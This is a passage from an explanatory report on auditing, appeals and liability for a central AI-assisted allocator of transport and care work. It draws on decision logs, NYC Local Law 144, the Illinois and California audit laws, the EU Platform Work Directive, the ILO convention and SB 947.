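The last remedy is to limit how quickly the allocator can move work away from a failing organisation. Suppose four transport firms can each handle 100 trips an hour and each has 85. If one fails and the allocator spreads its trips over the other three, each gets about 113 and all three run late. With a cap of 100 trips an hour per firm, the allocator moves 45 of the trips and holds back the other 40. Microsoft is planning something similar for its servers, with smaller failure zones and separate pools of capacity. The cap makes 40 passengers an hour wait even on days when the drivers could have taken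 them, so a dispatcher needs the power to exceed it for someone who can't wait.

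## Records and audits

After an outage, someone has to find out which tasks went wrong and why. A transport firm that lost half its work last month wants to know the reason, and a regulator may suspect that the operator's own firm gets the best jobs. None of them could observe the allocations being made, so they depend on the system's records and on someone they trust to check those records.

### What the decision log has to contain

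A decision log stores a record of an allocation in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it. In the earlier three-task example, with an hour of delay valued at €20, task 2 went to B even though C had the best (lowest) score, because C had room for only two tasks. An inspector who saw only the scores might suspect a mistake or favouritism, so the log for each task must identify the other tasks in the same batch and show how much capacity each organisation had left.

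Suppose a fourth firm, D, was also on the register. The entries for task 2 might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | The hospital's message and the structured record made from it | Nobody can tell a misread request from a bad match |
| Eligible candidates | A, B and C, with the prices, delays and capacity on file at that moment | A decision based on old data looks like faulty arithmetic |
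| Exclusions and reasons | D, because its licence had expired | A firm that never reached the scoring leaves no trace |
| Scores | A 210, B 180, C 170 | Nobody can check the calculation |
| Weights | €20 an hour, with the version of the rules and who approved it | A changed weight looks like a change in the firms |
| Model version | The language model, its instructions and the solver | Nobody can trace a fault to an update |
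| Human changes | None, or who changed what and why | The software gets the blame for a person's decision |
| Result | B finished in four hours and the hospital confirmed it | Nobody can compare promises with performance |

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes the minimum evidence an AI agent should leave when it changes something in the outside world. Its list has counterparts to most of these entries, and also includes the authority the agent acted under and a reference number from the outside system. For task 2, the reference number could be the job number in B's own books, which would let an inspector compare B's account with the operator's. The paper gives the example of a purchasing agent that correctly waits for a person's approval but doesn't record who gave it or what that person saw. The purchase may be sound, but nobody can show that afterwards.

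Koch and Wellbrock built the list from 24 published sources and haven't tested it. They predict that full records would make disputes cheaper to settle, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

The operator's log also doesn't cover what happens inside a firm's own systems. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a record with one entry for every handoff between agents. For the allocator, that would mean attaching to the log the signed reports that firms and their subcontractors send back.

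At 50 kilobytes per decision, records of 12,000 decisions a day take up about 220 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A bigger worry than storage is that the operator keeps the evidence of its own conduct. It could send the supervisor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, so that the supervisor could detect any later edit, though not an entry that was false from the start.

### Replaying a language model's decisions

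An inspector who reruns the solver on the same figures should get the same total, and the same allocation if the operator fixed a rule for ties. A language model normally chooses each word with some randomness, so the same hospital message can produce a different record on a second run. Turning the randomness off helps, but small rounding differences on shared servers can still occasionally change a word, possibly an important one such as "stretcher". Suppliers also retire old models, so the version that made the decision may no longer be available a year or two later.

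The log should therefore store the model's output, so that the inspector can check the rest by arithmetic without rerunning the model. To investigate how the model interpreted the message, she can run it on the same message many times. Suppose 96 of 100 runs record that the patient needs a stretcher, and the other four omit this, as the original run did. The model will probably make the same mistake in about 4% of similar requests. Someone who reran the message only once would almost certainly get the right answer, and might wrongly conclude that the hospital had originally sent a different message.

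An auditor learns much less from replaying a decision if the model also chose the firm. She would have no scores or weights to check, only the text the model read and the name it picked. This is another reason to leave the matching to ordinary code.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log would record one patient's address, that she can't walk far and that her front door doesn't lock. It would also include similar details about thousands of other patients, and every firm's prices. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but an auditor would want it kept for years.

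Splitting the log eases the conflict between privacy and auditing. The operator could replace names with codes, give the key to a separate body, delete addresses after a few months, and keep the scores, weights and exclusions for longer. But a pick-up time in a small village may be enough to identify someone without her name. The deletion date also has to fall after the deadline for complaints, or the operator could lawfully destroy evidence of its mistakes.

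Deleting too much creates a different problem, because an auditor can't find out whether disabled patients wait longer if nobody recorded who is disabled.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with, since the auditor can see things that the public and the other firms can't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315 in 2026, gives auditors of AI developers all the material they reasonably need, unredacted. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict notes and copies. The public gets a redacted report, in which the developer generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

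An allocator's auditor needs to recalculate thousands of decisions, so restrictions on copying would seriously hinder her. She would have to bring her own software to the operator's premises and run it there.

### Four tests

With a usable log and a test copy of the allocator, an auditor can look for four kinds of fault.

| Question | Inputs | Method | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the allocator follow the published rules? | The logs, the rules in force that day, an outside licence register | Apply the rules and repeat the assignment with separate software | An unlicensed firm gets a task, or the winner differs and no person changed it |
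| Does changing one detail improperly change the allocation? | Stored requests, the test copy | Change only the patient's name, for example, and run the request again | The winner changes more often than it does when nothing changes |
| Does the operator favour its affiliates? | The logs, ownership records, results for customers | Compare how often affiliates and independent firms win when they offer similar service | Affiliates win far more than half of the even contests |
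| Do results drift after an update? | A fixed set of past requests, the old and new versions | Run both versions before release, then follow the live results | Work moves between firms in ways the operator didn't announce |

The rules test needs facts from outside the operator's systems. In another of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, a purchasing agent relies on an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that is no longer approved. An auditor who compared the order with the same record would find nothing wrong. With an outside register, software can check all 12,000 decisions a day, including checking licences before dispatch. Koch and Wellbrock would enforce a rule at the moment of action if the rule is clear and software can detect a breach in time to stop it. That suits an expired licence but not favouritism, which can't be detected from a single allocation.

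An auditor who tests an allocator by changing one input needs a baseline, because a language model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same. Suppose she reruns 1,000 requests unchanged and 20 allocations come out differently. She then swaps the patients' surnames for ones common in an ethnic minority, and 80 differ. The names probably account for about 60 of those, but she still has to check whether the patients ended up with longer waits or worse service. Even if the names made no difference, the allocator could still be treating the group worse based on postcodes. Some details should change the allocation, such as a patient's need for a van with a wheelchair lift, so someone has to decide in advance which details the allocator may take into account.

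For the third test, suppose an affiliate and an independent firm offer nearly the same service in 400 cases. Without favouritism, the affiliate should win about 200, and chance alone would rarely take it above 220. If it wins 240, the operator needs to explain why.

The test depends on what counts as similar service. An auditor who compared only Kakao drivers with equal scores would have missed any advantage that the franchise got from acceptance rates, because those rates were already in the score. Auditors should instead compare what customers receive, such as price and waiting time, and then rerun the allocation without the disputed criterion. Suppose the affiliate's share then drops from 60% to 45%. If customers wait no longer, the criterion did little for them, but if they wait much longer, the operator has a reasonable defence for using it.

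Drift is easiest to measure just before an update goes live, by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 2,000 requests, and 45 of those changes move work from small firms to large ones. That would be strange if the operator had described the update as a correction to its maps. The auditor should keep some of the requests secret, because an operator that knows them all can adjust an update to pass. The auditor also has to follow the live results, since changes in firms' scores can shift the allocation without any update.

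### How much a random sample can show

Software can't judge every decision. Somebody may need to read the file or phone the patient to find out whether a carer was suitable, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose she checks 400 randomly chosen decisions and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

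(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75%.

An approximation is to divide three by the sample size. Among 12,000 decisions a day, 0.75% is 90 violations. There may be none, but the sample can't rule out 90.

Auditing time rises quickly as the limit tightens. Lowering the limit to 12 violations a day takes a clean sample of 3,000 decisions, or 300 hours of work at six minutes each. Lowering it to close to one a day takes 30,000 decisions and 3,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation she sees. If she recognises only 70% of them, a clean sample of 400 is compatible with nearly 130 violations a day.

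Random samples are especially bad at finding rare, severe harms. Suppose 60 of the day's tasks are visits to people on ventilators, and two of those visits go to carers without the right training. A random sample of 400 tasks from that day has about a 7% chance of including at least one of the two. Checking all 60 visits would take six hours and find both.

An auditor would want targeted samples of tasks that could kill someone, along with permanent removals from the register, cases where a person overruled the system, and complaints. She can't estimate the overall violation rate from these, because she chose them for being risky. She also can't rely on complaints alone to find harm, since many patients will never know that a better-qualified carer was free.

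### Who carries out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paid by the operator | Often good, but the operator may narrow the scope | Weak if the firm wants next year's contract |
| Public inspector | As much as the law allows, usually during occasional visits | Strong towards the operator, less so towards the government that sets the budget |
| Resident monitor | Continuous, with live data and staff to question | Strong if someone else pays and appoints the monitor, though close contact may weaken it |
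| Workers or their union | Their own records, but not the weights or other people's scores | Strong towards the operator, though workers have their own stake in the result |

Workers can use audits to answer questions that nobody else asked. Uber drivers in Britain, for example, used their own data to measure unpaid waiting. But workers would struggle to apply the third test, because a driver's records show the trips he got and not the ones that went to an affiliate. Resident monitors are best placed to apply it. Some electricity markets already have them, and California is considering something similar for AI. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an executive order of September 2026 asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing state-approved verifiers inside leading AI companies.

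Rules about money can make a paid auditor more independent. The Illinois act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It also forbids making payment depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. A supervisor could instead choose the allocator's auditor and bill the operator.

### New York's mandatory bias audits

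New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make audits of automated decisions compulsory. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had them independently audited for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

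Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools in New York and employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software.

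Many of the audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. In 16% of reports, the auditor used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some of these audits gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, so they didn't test the tool.

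Missing data was an even more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and those applicants were left out of the calculations. Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex applied in the example above. If they were all women and the tool selected none of them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53, a clear disadvantage for women. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2, a clear advantage. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases.

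Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the most extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. Even without adjustment, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

The audits were also a poor way to detect drift. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Readers can't tell whether it never failed one or employers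 didn't publish the failures.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but they published their data and code so that others can check the counts.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to 100 Percent Bronx's summary of the review (2025). Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had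 no reason to complain.

Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts many of the audits the law requires, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Oversight of the city's own software has a similar weakness, because it relies on agencies to say which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

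This evidence shows that a duty to publish an audit achieves little when employers can decide whether they are covered, auditors can choose convenient data and the enforcing body rarely checks. It does not measure whether hiring became fairer. The law may have led some employers to quietly drop a bad tool, and that would not have shown up in either review.

A central allocator would avoid some of these problems, because everyone in the region would know it exists and a supervisor would have one operator to inspect instead of thousands of employers. The other problems would remain. If the operator didn't know who owned a fifth of its firms, an audit of whether it favoured affiliates could be as uncertain as New York's ratios.

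### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether they have substantially complied. Developers have 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

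An allocator's operator would normally fall outside the act, because it would buy access to a model instead of training one. Even if the operator qualified, the audit would cover the wrong risks. The framework deals with catastrophes, defined as single incidents of certain kinds, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Sending a thousand patients to the wrong clinic or withholding work from a competitor wouldn't count.

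California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or have a relationship with the company that would impair their judgement. Their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had, and they must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

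One safeguard weakened as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes the bill's author as saying that the industry couldn't be left to "simply grade its own homework". But according to Mondaq, neither AB 1405 nor its companion, SB 813, requires any company to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditor. The executive order brought the start of the registry forward to 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

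AB 1405 could affect an allocator, because its definition covers any AI system, regardless of the developer's size. If another California law required the operator to maintain certain controls, only a registered auditor could sell the operator an audit of those controls. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes California's SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits but wouldn't apply to an allocator. New York City's Local Law 144 wouldn't normally apply, since it covers hiring and promotion rather than the assignment of trips.

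A region that wanted its allocator audited could copy the useful parts of these laws into the operator's contract, including Illinois's provision for auditor access and California's duty to disclose gaps. Gerchick and colleagues would add a public archive, run by the enforcing agency, where every audit includes the tool's version number and nobody can overwrite earlier reports.

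## Explanation, human review and appeal

An audit shows a supervisor how the allocator treats people in general, but a driver who is locked out of his account needs someone to review his individual case, with the power to restore his access. Organisations may also need this kind of review, although the law gives them much less right to it.

### One driver's appeal

Take the driver with the broken heater again, whose six one-star ratings in a day pulled his average down to 4.52. Suppose that the operator suspends everyone below 4.6 instead of offering them fewer trips. A working appeal would have seven parts:

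1. The operator tells him that it has suspended him, from when, and how to challenge it. Otherwise he might spend a week thinking that business was slow.
2. It gives reasons he can check. "Low customer satisfaction" is no use to him. He needs the rule (an average of at least 4.6 over 50 ratings), his own figure and the ratings that brought it down.
3. It shows him the data, without passengers' names. He notices that all six ratings came from one day and one van.
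4. Someone who took no part in the suspension reviews it. She can read the decision log, phone the transport firm about the heater and reverse the decision herself.
5. While she does this, he continues to get some trips.
6. If he wins, the operator reopens his account, removes the six ratings, corrects any copies that other firms hold and makes up his lost earnings. His average returns to 5.
7. The operator changes the rule so that complaints about a van count against the van, then looks for other drivers in the same position.

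Operators are likely to resist the fifth part. At nine trips a day and €30 a trip, a driver suspended during a review of ten working days would lose €2,700, and he might give up and find other work before it ended. A driver accused of violence would still have to stay suspended during the review, so he should get a decision sooner, perhaps within two days.

Correcting only the decisions that are appealed doesn't help people who never appeal. If a rule wrongly suspended 40 drivers and one in ten appealed, 36 would still be without work even if the reviewer decided every appeal correctly.

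### A care agency with no visits

Suppose a care agency that usually gets 40 visits a day gets none for two days. Nobody has suspended it, so there may be no decision to appeal against. The registry might wrongly list its renewed licence as expired, somebody might have changed a weight in the allocation system, or a competitor might have cut its prices.

The operator would need a rule for when to send a notice, such as when an organisation's weekly tasks fall by more than half. It could tell an agency's manager that the allocator excluded the agency from all 900 visits that week because of its licence, in which case she would send in a certificate. Or it could tell her that the agency was eligible for all 900 but lost most of them by less than €5, in which case she would think about her prices. Exact margins would let her work out what her competitors charge, so the operator should report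 them in bands.

A reviewer can correct a wrong licence date immediately. If someone disputes a weight, the reviewer can check that the operator applied the approved one, but the people who set the weights have to decide whether to change it, because a change would take work from other agencies that have had no chance to object.

The agency also needs interim protection if it has few other customers. In the earlier example, Supplier A got 90% of its income from the allocator and had enough savings to last four weeks without it. If it kept half of its usual tasks during a review and its costs stayed the same, it would lose money half as fast and could last eight weeks.

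The agency's loss is harder to remedy than the driver's. After ten days, the agency has lost 400 visits, which other carers have already made. Giving it 400 extra visits would take work from agencies that did nothing wrong and send unfamiliar carers into patients' homes. Paying the agency or giving it priority for new patients would do less damage.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let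 the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Companies can try to avoid the rule on automated decisions by arguing that a person made the decision, or that somebody else did. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, made the second argument when a woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had calculated her score. It outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, even though the lender couldn't.

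The same reasoning could apply to an allocator that keeps one rating for each driver. If a transport firm rejects an applicant mainly because of his 4.52 rating, the allocator's operator may have made an automated decision about him, even though the firm sent the rejection.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal, supported by Worker Info Exchange, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some of them for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that this review was more than symbolic. It also treated automated trip assignment and fare setting as decisions with significant effects. The court ordered Uber to explain how it made these decisions, and Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores. The drivers were entitled to know which factors counted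 and how much, but not to see the complete algorithm.

These rulings make it risky to have someone approve every suspension in a few seconds. They also apply to ordinary work allocation, at least when it affects how much a person earns.

A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), dealt with what makes an explanation good enough. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to understand how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be. The driver, for example, could be told in one sentence that his average would be 5 without the ratings from that van. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court see the material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against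 the person's right to an explanation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, avoids much of the argument about the word "solely" because most of its rules on algorithmic management cover both fully automated decisions and those people make with software support. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the directive also presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

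Platforms must tell workers in writing which automated systems they use, what data goes into them, and the main parameters and their relative importance. They have to do this by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. If an allocator raised the weight on delay, as in the three-task example, affected drivers would have to be told first. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform.

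The Directive requires a platform to evaluate every two years how automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved. The platform must have enough trained staff with authority to override the software, and it may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any decision that does equivalent harm, so an automatic suspension at 4.6 would break the rules.

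Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision the software took or supported, and talk to a contact person about it. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension, a refused payment or a similarly serious decision no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

But the Directive requires the platform to correct a bad decision only if it infringes the worker's rights. The driver with the broken heater may find that a person confirmed his suspension, the reasons were accurate and no law forbids a threshold of 4.6. The platform would then have to send him a careful written reply, but not necessarily restore his account.

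The deadline for correcting a decision can also pass before the driver receives a reply. The platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", which most naturally means the original decision. If the driver waits ten days before asking for a review, the reply can arrive on day 24, ten days after the deadline. The suspension can stay in force throughout, since the Directive contains no rule on interim protection.

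The reviewer works for the platform, but workers must also have access to impartial dispute resolution. A court can order the platform to disclose even confidential evidence. The platform may not retaliate against anyone who complains. Fines for breaking the rules on algorithmic management can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change one. The representatives can bring an expert, and the platform must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The platform can still go ahead after hearing their objections. Where workers have no representatives, the platform must inform them directly but does not have to consult them.

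A central allocator may not be a "digital labour platform". The definition covers only services in which organising individuals' paid work is an essential part, and an operator could argue that it only chooses firms. If the Directive does apply, the transport firm would probably be an intermediary, because it has one contract with the operator and another with the driver. The driver would then have the same protection as someone who dealt with the operator directly. If the Directive doesn't apply, he is in the position that Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes, in which workers under similar automated control have different safeguards depending on whether they work through a platform or a conventional organisation.

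### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On 27 October, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that no country had fully done so. By late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

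Four countries, including Lithuania, had implemented the Directive by the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing the same count, reports that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the Directive into effect.

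Countries that miss the deadline for implementing the Directive may still have relevant rules. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Spain and Belgium had introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. The GDPR also applies throughout the EU. But when a country hasn't implemented a directive on time, EU law generally lets people rely on it only against public bodies, and only where a provision is clear enough. A driver in such a country might therefore be able to use the Directive against a public agency's allocator, but not against a private one.

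National versions will differ. Estonia chose the minimum in its July draft, which required a person to take part in dismissals, account blocks and limits on payment. Деловые ведомости's *Платформы довольны* (2026) quoted the ride-hailing company Bolt as pleased with the draft. Poland's draft goes further and extends the presumption of employment to intermediaries. Under such a law, a transport firm that got its trips from an allocator could be presumed to be the employer of its self-employed drivers.

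The European Commission had not announced legal action against the late countries by early December. On deadline day it urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported, and a spokesperson later said it would act when necessary. The Commission usually starts with a letter giving a country two months to reply, then sends a formal request to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action over missed law deadlines* describes such letters, which the Commission sent in July 2026 over directives due in May. At that pace, the first letters about platform work would go out around early February 2027.

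Fines come much later. In 2025, Germany had to pay €34 million for missing the 2021 deadline to implement a directive on whistle-blowers.

### ILO Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained.

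The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would require countries to make platforms tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers could get a written explanation, on request, of a significant decision that harmed their working arrangements or access to work. They could also get a review, "as appropriate", of decisions involving unpaid money, suspension, deactivation or termination. The platform would need "appropriate human involvement".

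These duties are looser than the Directive's. The Convention sets no deadline in days and doesn't require a person to decide whether to suspend someone. But its definition of a platform covers a business that merely "facilitates" work, which would make it harder for an allocator's operator to argue that it only chooses firms. Countries must also divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, so the transport firm and the operator couldn't keep referring the driver to each other indefinitely.

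Another clause requires countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026) warns that companies could use the clause to keep their algorithms secret, because the text doesn't require countries to weigh secrecy against workers' rights. Countries could address this danger by following the Court of Justice's approach and letting a judge see the material. An accompanying recommendation might have given more detail, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

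The Convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification, so it couldn't take effect before June 2027 even if two countries had ratified it on the day it was adopted. In late November, Human Rights Watch was still urging EU countries to ratify it.

### California's law on automated firing

California's SB 947 applies to employers in general, not only to platforms. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete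 or misleading, the employer may not use it.

The employer must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and it must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data. In a case alleging that the employer failed to corroborate a result, once there is proof that the employer used software, it must show that it either complied or didn't rely primarily on the software.

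This puts the human check before the decision, when changing course is easiest. Corroboration is also stricter than approval, because the reviewer needs evidence and can't just judge the score plausible. But in the heater case, she might only look up the six ratings and confirm that they exist. The law doesn't require her to ask the driver what happened, and it gives him no right to a second review.

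The law also has no specific rules on allocating work. A driver whose offers fall from nine trips a day to three has lost most of his income, but he would have to argue that the reduction was discipline, which the law does not define.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, promised a copy of the last 12 months of data instead of a description, and at one stage let workers sue. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalty is $500 per violation, although a civil action can also seek punitive damages. A year earlier, the governor vetoed a bill that would also have required employers to give advance notice of automated systems, according to HR Dive.

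It is unclear how far the final law protects drivers who work through apps. The law mostly refers to employees, but its clause on the burden of proof still mentions "deactivation". It also counts as an employer anyone who controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions, even indirectly. That might include an allocator's operator if it sets a driver's schedule.

### What a participating organisation can demand

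The care agency can use almost none of these rights, because they belong to individuals. The nearest equivalent for a business in EU law is Regulation 2019/1150, which protects businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms. A platform must give such a business reasons for suspending it, and 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. It must also disclose the main parameters behind its rankings. The table compares these businesses' rights with those of individuals.

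| | Worker under the EU Directive | Employee under SB 947 | Business under Regulation 2019/1150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a suspension or dismissal | By the day it takes effect | With the decision | By the day a suspension takes effect |
| Reasons | For any decision that software took or supported | That software was the primary basis and a person corroborated it | For restrictions, suspensions and terminations |
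| Data | Main parameters and their importance, own ratings | Description of own data | Main ranking parameters |
| Review | Written reply within two weeks | Before the decision only | Internal complaints system, unless the platform is small |
| Interim protection | None specified | The Labor Commissioner can order it | None specified |
| Correction of the system | Required if a decision infringed rights | None specified | None specified |

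Even the third column may not apply to the agency. The regulation covers platforms that help businesses deal directly with consumers, but a hospital or health authority requests and pays for the agency's visits. The operator could also say it hadn't restricted anyone if work went elsewhere because of a new weight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

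The agency would be left with its contract, competition law and, if the operator is a public body, the general rules on fair administrative decisions. Competition cases are too slow for an agency with little savings, as the Kakao dispute showed. A contract could give the agency a notice, a reply within days and a minimum amount of work during a review, but an agency that depends heavily on the allocator has little power to bargain for these terms.

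The agency's carers might have a right to an explanation that its manager lacks. If the allocator counts as a platform, a carer who gets no visits could ask why under the Directive. A truthful answer would be that the registry lists her agency's licence as expired, and she could then tell her manager. No court has ruled on such a case.

A self-employed carer could find that neither set of rights fully covers her. The Directive's rules on explanation and review don't apply to anyone who also counts as a business user under Regulation 2019/1150, as she might if she sold visits directly to patients. A person would still have to make any decision to suspend her, but she would lose the right to a reply within two weeks.

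## Who answers for harm

When an allocator's mistake hurts someone, asking who was responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who has to explain it, or who has to pay for it. The answers often differ. A driver who sets off late because he got the job late helped cause the delay without neglecting any duty. An insurer pays for accidents it had no part in. A minister may have to explain to parliament a mistake made by an official she has never met.

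The last three usually fall to the employer within a single company, but under a central allocator they can fall to separate organisations, each of which can truthfully say that the others are partly responsible.

### A late patient transfer

In this invented case, a man in a small hospital has a blocked artery in his leg. Surgeons at a specialist centre can save the leg if he arrives within three hours of the hospital's request. The drive takes one hour, but he arrives after three and a half and loses the leg. Four mistakes delayed him:

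- The vendor's language model recorded "as soon as you can" as routine, so the request waited 35 minutes. The vendor knew from its tests that the model misread about 2% of urgent requests, and its manual mentioned this.
- The transport firm had reported a free vehicle when it had none. It took 40 minutes to admit this and hand the trip back.
- The system warned the operator that the trip had no vehicle. The duty manager dismissed the warning, and 35 minutes passed before she acted on a second one.
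- The health authority had valued an hour of delay at €8 for every kind of transfer, although doctors had asked for more in emergencies. The allocator therefore chose a cheap replacement firm whose vehicle was 40 minutes further away.

He would have arrived in time if any one of these delays had been avoided. With only one of them, he would have arrived within 100 minutes, so each party can say that its mistake was small and would have done no damage if the others had done their jobs. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone whose part was big enough to blame.

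Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. By that test, all four parties caused the injury. If a traffic jam had added another 45 minutes, he would have arrived after 255 minutes. Removing any one party's delay would still have left him too late, so each could show that its own mistake made no difference. Courts in some countries have other tests for these cases, such as whether a party materially contributed to the harm.

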